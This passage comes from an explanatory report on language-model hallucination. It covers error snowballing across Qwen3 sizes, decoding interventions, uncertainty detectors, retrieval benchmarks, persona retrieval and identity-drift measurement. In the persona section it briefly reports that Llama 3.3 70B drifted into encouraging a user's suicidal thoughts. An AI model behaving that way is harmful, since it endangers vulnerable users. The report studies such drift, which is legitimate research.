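| 0.6 | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 89.0% | 3% | 92% |
| 1.7 | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 65.6% | 34% | 88% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 58.8% | 40% | 82% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 49.8% | 75% | 87% |
| 14 | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 53.6% | 31% | 70% |
| 32 | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 45.0% | 90% | 85% |

On LongFact++, the largest model's error rate rises proportionally much faster than the smallest model's, but the largest model is still far more accurate at the end of the answer. Its error rate rises by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for the smallest model and 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The biographies show a similar pattern, with final error rates of about 99% for the smallest model and 45% for the largest. On WildHallucinations, the largest model loses most of its lead by the end of the answer, but those estimates rest on only 48 subjects, and the 14-billion-parameter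 model does better than the 32-billion one. The largest model still does better over the whole answer, with 63% of its claims unsupported, compared with 84% for the smallest.

The relative rise also favours models that start out bad, because the rate of unsupported claims can't exceed 100%. If 90% of a model's claims are unsupported at the start, the rate can rise by at most 11% in relative terms. The study's headline result, a 39-fold growth in decay, compares Qwen3 1.7B, which starts at 90% on the biographies, with Qwen3 32B, which starts at 14%.

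Odds avoid this ceiling, and we can calculate them from Chakrabarti's statistical model. Over the course of a LongFact++ answer, the odds that a claim is unsupported grow by a factor of about 1.5 for Qwen3 0.6B, 2.7 for the 4B model and 3.1 for the 32B model. So larger models decay faster by this measure, though most of the increase comes between the two smaller sizes. On the biographies, the same measure rises with size in Qwen3 but falls in Llama and OLMo.

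Zhao and colleagues' explanation could account for some of this. A small model has few reliable facts to use up, so its accuracy is low from the start.

### When one false claim follows another

Chakrabarti looked for snowballing more directly by comparing claims that follow a false claim with claims that follow a true one. This table covers only answers that contained both kinds, which excludes topics the model knew nothing about.

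| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk rises steadily with size, but the gap between the two columns stays at 20 or 21 percentage points from 1.7B upwards. Beyond that size, the relative risk grows because larger models make fewer errors. Even after a false claim, the 8B model errs less often than the 0.6B model does after a true one.

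This comparison can't establish that one false claim causes the next, because errors can cluster for other reasons. If an answer contains an easy passage and an obscure one, errors will cluster in the obscure one. They will also cluster towards the end if reliable facts run out there.

Chakrabarti's account of the cause relies on comparing each model with a stronger one. For every possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

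δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x),

where p is the model's probability and q is the stronger model's. Averaged over the tokens the model might choose, the square of the disagreement splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

If a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the stronger model gives them 80% and 20%, the values of δ are −0.47 and 0.92, with an average of 0.22 and a variance of 0.48. The average measures how far the model is from the stronger one overall. The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much δ depends on which token the software picks.

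As models grow, both the average and the variance of their disagreement with Qwen3 32B shrink, but the average shrinks faster. The variance's share of the squared disagreement therefore rises from 31% for the 1.7B model to 49% for the 14B model. This doesn't make the larger model less reliable, because its variance is still smaller.

### Reducing the spread

An intervention provides stronger evidence that token choices matter. Chakrabarti ran the stronger model alongside the weaker one as it wrote. Whenever the stronger model was unusually confident in a token that the weaker one underrated, the software changed the weaker model's probabilities for two tokens, either immediately or shortly afterwards. The new probabilities were proportional to

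p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)),

where μ is the average disagreement. The term with λ makes tokens less likely if their disagreement is far from the average, and ν keeps the average itself unchanged.

This reduced later unsupported claims by 35–74% in six models from three families. The share of later claims that were unsupported fell from 46% to 12% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 61% to 39% in OLMo 3 7B. The answers stayed about the same length and contained about as many claims. Attempts to increase the variance in the Qwen3 and OLMo models brought little or no benefit, which suggests disturbing the text at random would not have been enough.

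The percentages are upper estimates, because Chakrabarti selected the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The Qwen3 and OLMo results come from only about 20 answers per model. More importantly, the method uses information from the stronger model to decide when to act and which tokens to suppress. Keeping the average disagreement fixed limits this help but doesn't remove it. Anyone who can run the stronger model could use it to write the answer. Chakrabarti presents the result as a ceiling for such methods, not as a practical tool.

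A narrower version changed only the tokens between two consecutive false claims, and 21–60% of the second claims were then no longer false. This is weaker evidence because Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim had been false, so any change to the random choices could have made some of them true. In the table above, Qwen3 8B followed a false claim with a true one half the time without intervention.

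### What a model's own uncertainty can reveal

Some detectors look for hallucinations by measuring a model's uncertainty, without consulting any other source. One of them, semantic entropy, generates several answers to the same prompt, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. The previous section's safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers differ, uses the same idea.

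Chakrabarti argues that such detectors miss snowballed errors. The model's uncertainty about the next token rises sharply at the first false claim in an answer, but half of the rise disappears within one token. The spread of its disagreement with the stronger model takes three to five tokens to fall by half. Semantic entropy was also 28–34% lower for false claims that immediately followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer, so the detector flagged them less strongly. These follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as first false claims.

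The detector may still catch a claim with a lower score, depending on how true claims score and where the user sets the threshold. The low score may also have a simpler explanation in how the method treats missing details. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 fresh answers to the original prompt. If a detail follows from an earlier mistake, most of those answers won't mention it, and the method counts these omissions as agreement.

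Chakrabarti's abstract overstates this failure by calling it "invisible to the model itself". When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about its own snowballed claims in a new conversation, it recognised most of them as false. Asking again without the original context may catch errors that measuring uncertainty while the model writes misses.

### Errors over many steps

Errors can also carry over from one reply to the next. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that required no stored knowledge. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, except the two with 4 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3 32B had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

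Larger models worked correctly for more steps, and a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase that number. In the earlier formula, the probability of t correct steps in a row is pᵗ, where p is the accuracy per step. This probability is one half when t = ln(0.5) / ln(p), so a model has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error at 99% accuracy, and 693 steps at 99.9%.

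In practice, accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the history and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy improved with size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so size largely solved the problem of length. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell in all of these models, including the largest, so self-conditioning persisted even at that scale.

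This need not contradict Zhao and colleagues' result. They planted an error in one sentence of an otherwise mostly accurate biography, whereas Sinha and colleagues filled up to the entire history with wrong answers in an identical format. A single error may have much less influence than a long series of them.

Switching on reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to solve the task instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. Prompting a model to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, which suggests that the training made the difference.

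For models that don't reason, deleting earlier turns from the context helped, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly. Earlier turns can be deleted only when the model doesn't need them, and in ordinary conversation it usually does.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, could add over 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

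### Random errors and consistent errors

A long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to go off course. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they get things wrong. They gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model has high bias if it picks the same wrong option every time, and high variance if it picks a different option on each attempt. The share of error due to variance measures how random the mistakes are, regardless of how many there are.

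In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower total error on both easy and hard questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The share of error due to variance also fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. As with Chakrabarti's figures, variance can make up a larger share of the error even when both shrink. For example, if error falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and variance falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the share due to variance rises from a third to a half.

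In every model that Hägele and colleagues tested, errors were more random when the reasoning was longer. Because hard questions take longer to answer, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random. Setting a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and in most models made the errors slightly less random. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that an attempt is going badly, so cutting it short wouldn't necessarily help.

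Averaging several attempts reduces random errors. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaging n answers divided the variance by about n and left the bias unchanged. Averaging would not correct a misconception that the model repeats every time. Averaging is also harder to use when a model takes actions, since an agent that has sent an email can't undo it and try again.

### Adding a memory

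All of these experiments kept the same basic design. Other researchers have compared different designs at equal size.

One proposal is to give the model a memory it can look things up in. An ordinary transformer reconstructs familiar facts and phrases through computation, layer by layer. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a layer that compares the model's current state with a very large set of keys and reads only the few entries that match best. A 12-layer model with this memory outperformed an ordinary 24-layer one and ran twice as fast. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to 128 billion memory parameters. Their models outperformed mixture-of-experts models that had the same number of parameters and used the same computation, especially on factual tasks.

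*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler kind of memory called Engram, developed at DeepSeek. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to find an entry in a large lookup table, and the model then weights that entry according to the wider context. The researchers started with a 26.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and moved 5.7 billion parameters from the experts to the memory. The accompanying table compares these two versions with a smaller and a larger model. All four were trained on the same text and use the same number of parameters for each token.

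| Test | No experts or memory, 4.1B | Experts only, 26.7B | Experts and memory, 26.7B | Experts and larger memory, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

At equal size, the memory raised accuracy by about two percentage points on TriviaQA and by only 0.2 on PopQA, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding experts to the smallest model, from 4.1 to 26.7 billion parameters, had raised TriviaQA accuracy by nearly 16 points. In this experiment, the number of parameters mattered far more for factual recall than how the model used them.

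The larger gains were in reasoning and in finding information in long texts. Accuracy at retrieving several items from a long document rose from 84% to 97% in one test. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the memory saves the early layers from having to recognise common phrases. An ordinary model may need six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one particular person. The memory also takes over some of the work of attention, which leaves more attention for distant parts of the text.

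None of these tests scores abstention, so they don't show whether the memory changes how often a model guesses. The design gives little reason to expect a change, because the table returns an entry for any sequence of words, including one that never appeared in training. The model can learn to ignore a poor match, but nothing in the table marks a fact as missing.

### Parallel streams

Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, changed the architecture specifically to reduce hallucination. Their model processes the same text in several parallel streams and combines the results, much as an investor spreads money over several assets. If each of P streams has random errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between streams is ρ, the combined variance is

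σ² × ((1 − ρ)/P + ρ).

With four independent streams, the variance falls to a quarter. If the correlation between streams is 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%, and if the streams are identical it doesn't fall at all. The training therefore penalises streams for producing similar internal representations.

With two streams, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 48.1% on the summarisation part of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, compared with 40.0% for a one-stream version with the same number of trainable parameters. On TruthfulQA, the two-stream version scored 44.2% and the one-stream version 40.3%. Most tests of factual recall showed no gain, because extra streams add no knowledge.

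Chakrabarti and Balachundhar report that hallucinations fell by up to 25.6%, and by 14.6% on average. These figures are relative increases in benchmark scores, using the best number of streams for each task. The largest increase was on HaluEval, where the score rose from about 40% to 50%. The error rate there fell from about 60% to 50%, a relative drop of about 17%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from differences between the streams. Four nearly identical streams improved scores by only 0.5%, so some difference seems necessary. But the version with the largest gain, 12.8%, had more similar streams than a version that gained 4.9%. The better version applied its changes only to the attention layers, so where the changes are made may matter as much as how different the streams become. The experiment shows that a design change can reduce some errors without adding parameters,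 but a model with half a billion parameters is too small to establish whether the same would happen in the models most people use.

### What the inevitability theorems prove

Several theorems state that language models will always hallucinate, which might seem to make the choice of architecture irrelevant. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses diagonalisation to prove this. We start with a numbered list of language models and a numbered list of all possible questions, then invent the true answers. For question 1 we choose an answer that model 1 doesn't give, for question 2 an answer that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

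The proof assumes that a program could generate the list of models, and it counts any difference from the invented truth as a hallucination. Those assumptions cover all real language models, whatever their design. But the proof only shows that there is some set of true answers for which they would all hallucinate. In the construction above, model 5 is wrong about every question from the fifth onwards because we chose the answers to make it wrong. We can't infer from this how often a real model is wrong about real birthdays or museums.

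Even an infinite number of errors can be a tiny fraction of all answers. Suppose questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a model is wrong only when the number is a perfect square. It makes infinitely many errors, but only 1,000 in the first million questions, and the share keeps falling after that. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which every language model hallucinates when judged against the same set of acceptable answers, whatever its architecture or training data. But it argues that hallucinations can still become rare enough to ignore.

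The theorem also requires that "I don't know" not be an acceptable answer to every question. Otherwise, a program that always gave that answer would never hallucinate.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another impossibility theorem and reviews the earlier ones. One earlier argument uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running, to show that no program can detect every hallucination. This doesn't rule out a fact-checker that catches nearly all the errors people encounter.

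Kalai and colleagues give a minimum error rate for facts that appear only once in the training data. But their theorem holds for any architecture, so a developer can't use it to predict which of two designs would hallucinate less.

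## Testing retrieval: supplying facts and persona details from outside

Instead of changing a model's size, training or design, a developer can use retrieval to give it something to read. To build an index, a program first splits the documents into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and searches for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

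similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q and d are the lists for the question and the passage. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The software inserts the best few passages into the context, and the model writes its answer as usual. Many current models can also call a web search engine, which has its own index.

With retrieval, a model doesn't need to recall a fact from its parameters. This helps both when the model never stored the fact and when it stored the fact but can't recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that failure to recall stored facts was the main problem in the strongest models.

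Several errors are still possible with retrieval. Suppose a user asks when a museum opened. The search may return a page about a different museum with the same name, or a page about the right one that names the architect but gives no date. If the page gives both a founding year and an opening year, the model may pick the wrong one. It may also ignore the page and give the year it remembers. The search often causes the error. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six models with web search about the news, and finding the relevant reports was the weakest step.

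### The same questions with and without search

With web search, models can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered about half of SimpleQA correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's thinking version reaches 95% with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are probably wrong, so the test can measure little further progress.

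Fan and colleagues built a harder test from 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging program looks up the source, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. In programming, the whole response counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

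| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rates without search were high partly because the models had to cite sources from memory. With search, Claude did slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse at law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

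On the research questions, search mostly fixed the references. The share of Claude's claims with a wrong reference fell from 39% to 7%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28% to 6%. But 30% of Claude's claims and 52% of GPT-5.2's still went beyond what the cited source supported. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. So a model may find the right paper, see only a summary and make up the details. The content figures are less certain than the reference figures, because in a sample of about 120 claims the judging program's results matched those of human reviewers on 97% of references but only 88% of content.

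### Answering from a document in the context

Other benchmarks leave out the search and give the model the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes FACTS Grounding v2, which supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based only on it. A response fails if any informative claim lacks support in the prompt, or if the response is too vague to answer the request.

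Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for keeping to a document in December 2025, at 74%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69%. On the same leaderboard's test of factual recall, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63%. Better factual recall evidently doesn't make a model better at keeping to a document.

These scores are probably too low, because the two models that judge the responses are too strict. People rated about 79% of a sample of 320 responses as accurate. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, rejected 17% and 27% of those accurate responses, though they also accepted some inaccurate ones. Averaging their verdicts would have given the sample a score of about 70%. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6% when the first version of the test launched, but that version used more lenient judges, so the drop between versions doesn't mean that models got worse.

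Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs a leaderboard based on summaries. Its revised version has more than 7,700 articles, and models must summarise each one using only the information in it. A detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate leaves out articles the model declined to summarise. Adding a true fact from memory breaks the instructions, so the detector may count it as an error.

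When the revised leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other reasoning models were also above 10%. Some of this gap may come from the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which Vectara developed because it saw limitations in existing detectors. FaithJudge gives a language model examples of hallucinations labelled by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists almost equal FaithJudge rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%). Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a lower rate (17%) than Qwen2.5 72B (21%). Neither ranking gives much reason to choose a larger model for summaries.

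### A small model with search or a large one without

Developers sell many models in two versions, a full one and a cheaper one that is presumably smaller. FACTS tests both kinds from memory and with search. The table's share of wrong answers covers every response in which the model neither answered correctly nor declined to answer, so it may include a few that the grader could not classify.

| Model | Correct, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Correct, with search | Wrong, with search |
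|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 34% | 75% | 19% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 70% | 67% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 35% | 64% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 64% | 60% | 18% |

When the models answer from memory, the cheaper versions trail the full versions by 32 to 43 percentage points. With search, they trail by 4 to 10 points and give fewer wrong answers than the full versions because they decline more questions.

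GPT-5 mini with search also gets more questions right than GPT-5 does from memory, but the two were tested on different questions. The recall questions each ask for one fact found in Wikipedia, while the search questions often require several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Cheng and colleagues also removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered without searching, which may put the Gemini models at a disadvantage.

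Fan and colleagues cite a SimpleQA score of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview, an older OpenAI model with web search. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 71%, the best of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested from memory. Search can therefore outweigh a large advantage in stored knowledge, at least for facts that are easy to find online. The models' sizes aren't known, so this isn't strictly a test of a smaller model against a larger one.

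Search can't replace the ability to reason about the results. Liquid AI's 1.7-billion-parameter model answered only 14% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, even with search. But if a company's users mostly ask about facts in its own documents, adding retrieval to a small model is likely to help more than buying a larger model without retrieval.

### How size changes the use of supplied text

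If larger models are better at using the text they are given, size and retrieval should reinforce each other. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *Better and Worse with Scale* that whether larger models are better at this depends on the text. They studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a token merely because it has appeared in the context.

Before a model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Kukreja and colleagues measured how much a sentence placed before a question changes the score of a token t:

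Δ(t) = logit(t with the sentence) − logit(t without it).

The factual prompts covered 47 kinds of relation, such as countries and their capitals. The table uses "The capital of Germany is" as an example and gives average results for the smallest and largest of seven Cerebras-GPT models.

| Type of sentence | Example | Wrong token | Δ at 111 million parameters | Δ at 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
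| False answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related fact | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 |

If the other scores stayed the same, a shift of 9.69 would multiply the odds of "Munich" by about 16,000, and a shift of 2.30 would multiply them by 10. False statements affect the largest model far less than the smallest, but a random word affects the largest model more than twice as much as the smallest. The false statement still affects the largest model slightly more than the random word does.

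Kukreja and colleagues fitted the size of each effect, Δ, to the curve Δ = a × Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was −0.33 for false answers, +0.09 for irrelevant sentences such as "The water is warm", and +0.22 for random words. With ten times as many parameters, the effect of false answers therefore falls by about half and that of random words rises by about two-thirds. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the context and at filtering out content that conflicts with stored knowledge. A random word contains no claim to filter, so only the copying has an effect.

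The same trends appeared in Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. This is good evidence that the number of parameters matters, not just the amount of training data. But these are base models, small by current standards, and the study looked at token scores rather than finished answers.

Resistance to false statements has a drawback for retrieval, because a model that discounts whatever conflicts with its memory could also reject corrections. In this experiment the text was wrong and the model's memory was usually more accurate. But if a company has moved its head office since training ended, a retrieved page with the new address would correct the model's memory. We can't tell from this experiment whether larger models are better at judging which source to trust or merely rely more on what they already know.

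Copying facts from a supplied record is an easier task, and size seems to help with it only up to a point. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, fine-tuned 19 models from the Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families to turn tables and other structured data into sentences. Despite the title, inconsistency mostly fell with size. "Exponentially" refers to the curve

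inconsistency = C × e^(βx) + D,

where x is the size in billions of parameters and β is negative. D is the level of inconsistency that remains however large the model gets. With β at −0.6, the slowest decline in their usual range, about 91% of the possible improvement has happened by 4 billion parameters. Mahapatra and colleagues likewise report that inconsistency drops quickly up to about 3–4 billion and then levels off.

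However, on two narrow datasets, about restaurants and video games, inconsistency rose with model size when the models always chose high-probability text instead of sampling at random. All the scores came from automatic metrics, and each family had only five to eight models, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Still, a developer who needs a model only to restate database records may gain little from using one much larger than 4 billion parameters.

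Longer documents leave more room for improvement. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5 mini scored 58%. The gap was 11 points before rounding, compared with 40 points on factual recall. The full versions of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 also outscored the cheaper ones.

### When the documents don't hold the answer

A search often returns text that is relevant but incomplete. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if the information in it makes some answer to the question plausible. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a document with a wrong answer can also be sufficient, and a program can check for sufficiency without knowing the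 correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro made this judgement with 93% accuracy on 115 difficult examples.

Joren and colleagues then tested several models on three sets of questions. In one of them, MuSiQue, 55% of the questions came with insufficient context. Ideally, a model would answer when it could and abstain otherwise, but adding documents made the models abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
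|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this decline is desirable, because the documents contain the answers to some of the questions. But when the context was insufficient, every model gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

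The three models in the table, which Joren and colleagues class as larger, did well when the context was sufficient but often gave wrong answers when it wasn't. Smaller models, from the Mistral and Gemma 2 families, often made errors or abstained even when the answer was available. The models come from different developers, so differences in training may explain the contrast just as well as size. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

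The strongest models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient, so blocking all such answers would discard many correct ones. Sometimes the models filled the gap from memory, and sometimes they guessed between two options. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence and withheld answers with a low combined score. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Fine-tuning on examples with "I don't know" worked less well, and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Rewarding abstention looks more promising, because it greatly reduced errors in Wei and colleagues' experiments even when the models had documents.

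### Storing a character's facts and values

The same method can supply missing details about a persona, such as where a character went to school. Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues built such a system in *ID-RAG* (2025) for generative agents, programs that use a language model to play a character in a simulation.

An ordinary language-model agent keeps its experiences and character traits in one long memory, where important traits can get lost among recent events. ID-RAG stores the traits separately as a graph of short statements, such as (Alice, is_politically, Conservative). Before each action, a language model reads the agent's current observations and plans, then chooses which kinds of statement to look for. The program retrieves the matching statements, turns them into sentences and adds them to the context the model uses to decide what to do.

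Platnick and colleagues tested this in a simulated town election with five agents over seven in-game hours. Two of the agents, the conservative candidate Alice and the progressive candidate Bob, had handmade profiles of about 15 statements each. In the baseline condition, the model had to infer their characters from long-term memory. A third condition put the whole profile into the context every time.

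The agents answered 20 questions about themselves to test how well they recalled their characters, and a program scored how similar each reply was to the correct answer. With GPT-4o mini, retrieval raised the final score from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob. These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of questions answered correctly. The agents could consult the graph during the quiz, so it partly tested whether the lookup worked. Each result is the average of only four runs.

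Behaviour improved less clearly. GPT-4.1 rated each action from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted the character. Alice's ratings rose with retrieval under both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Bob's ratings rose above the baseline only after the first few hours, even when his whole profile was in the context. Platnick and colleagues attribute his lower ratings partly to a conflict between his views and the election's focus on the environment. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B got ratings of around 9 in every condition, but only because its agents kept repeating a few safe actions.

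More persona information didn't always make the simulation faster. GPT-4o mini took an average of 524 minutes to finish without a profile, 409 with the full profile and 218 with retrieved statements. Platnick and colleagues link the longer times to agents that kept having repetitive conversations. GPT-4o finished fastest with the full profile. A more capable model may handle unnecessary details better, though the times also depend on how quickly OpenAI's servers responded.

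Retrieving a biography does not necessarily keep a character's manner or values stable. A profile can state that a tutor is patient, but the model still has to turn that word into patient replies, and the search may not select it when the user asks about algebra. Values are harder, because a statement such as "Bob values modernization" doesn't settle what he should do when modernization would harm a river. Everything else in the context also influences the reply and can outweigh the retrieved sentence, including messages from a user who is pushing the model towards a different role. Llama 3.3 70B drifted into encouraging suicidal thoughts even though it did not lack biographical facts.

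A stored profile can also preserve mistakes. ID-RAG is designed to let the agent add new beliefs and experiences to its graph, although Platnick and colleagues left this step out of their experiment. If the chatbot that invented a beach holiday had saved it this way, it would retrieve the holiday as fact in later conversations.

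## Scoring identity drift across model sizes

Retrieval can give a model facts about its character, such as which school the character went to, but the model still has to act like that character from one reply to the next. Studies seem to contradict each other on whether larger models do this better. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more, while Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* that larger models give steadier answers.

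The two studies measured different things. Choi and colleagues compared how a model described itself early and late in a conversation. Tosato and colleagues tested how much a model's answers depend on the order and wording of the questions. Other researchers assign a model a persona and check whether it stays consistent across tasks, such as writing an essay and chatting. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it may rate itself the same way whatever order the questions come in, but still shift from tutor to confidant over a long conversation.

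### What a questionnaire measures

Many of these studies use personality questionnaires written for people. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "Is talkative" and "Worries a lot", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism are the average ratings of the statements about each trait. Some statements count in reverse, so agreeing with "Tends to be quiet" lowers the extraversion score.

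A language model's score records how it describes itself when asked. Researchers can repeat the test thousands of times and compare the results, and a change in the score means something in the context has altered the self-description. The model's behaviour may not have changed in the same way. A tutoring model could keep rating itself as considerate while its replies to a struggling pupil became curt. Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour, and one that disputes whether personality tests are valid for language models.

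Tosato and colleagues told models to reply with a single digit and to guess if unsure, so a model could not respond that a statement like "Is depressed, blue" doesn't apply to it. They also adapted the questionnaires for language models, changing that statement to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as with the original questionnaires, so the human wording was not the main source of instability.

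### Thirty-six personal questions

In the persona-free conversations described earlier, Choi and colleagues had each of nine models talk to a copy of itself 20 times. The conversations covered 36 themes, including friendship, regrets and death. After themes 12, 24 and 36, the researchers added the conversation so far to the context and gave the model 14 questionnaires, which produce 40 scores. They counted a score as unchanged if statistical tests found no significant difference between the three points.

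The table gives the number of unchanged scores, with the maximum for each group in brackets.

| Model | Personality (12) | Relationships and interests (17) | Motivation (5) | Emotion (6) | Total (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
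| Qwen 2 7B | 11 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
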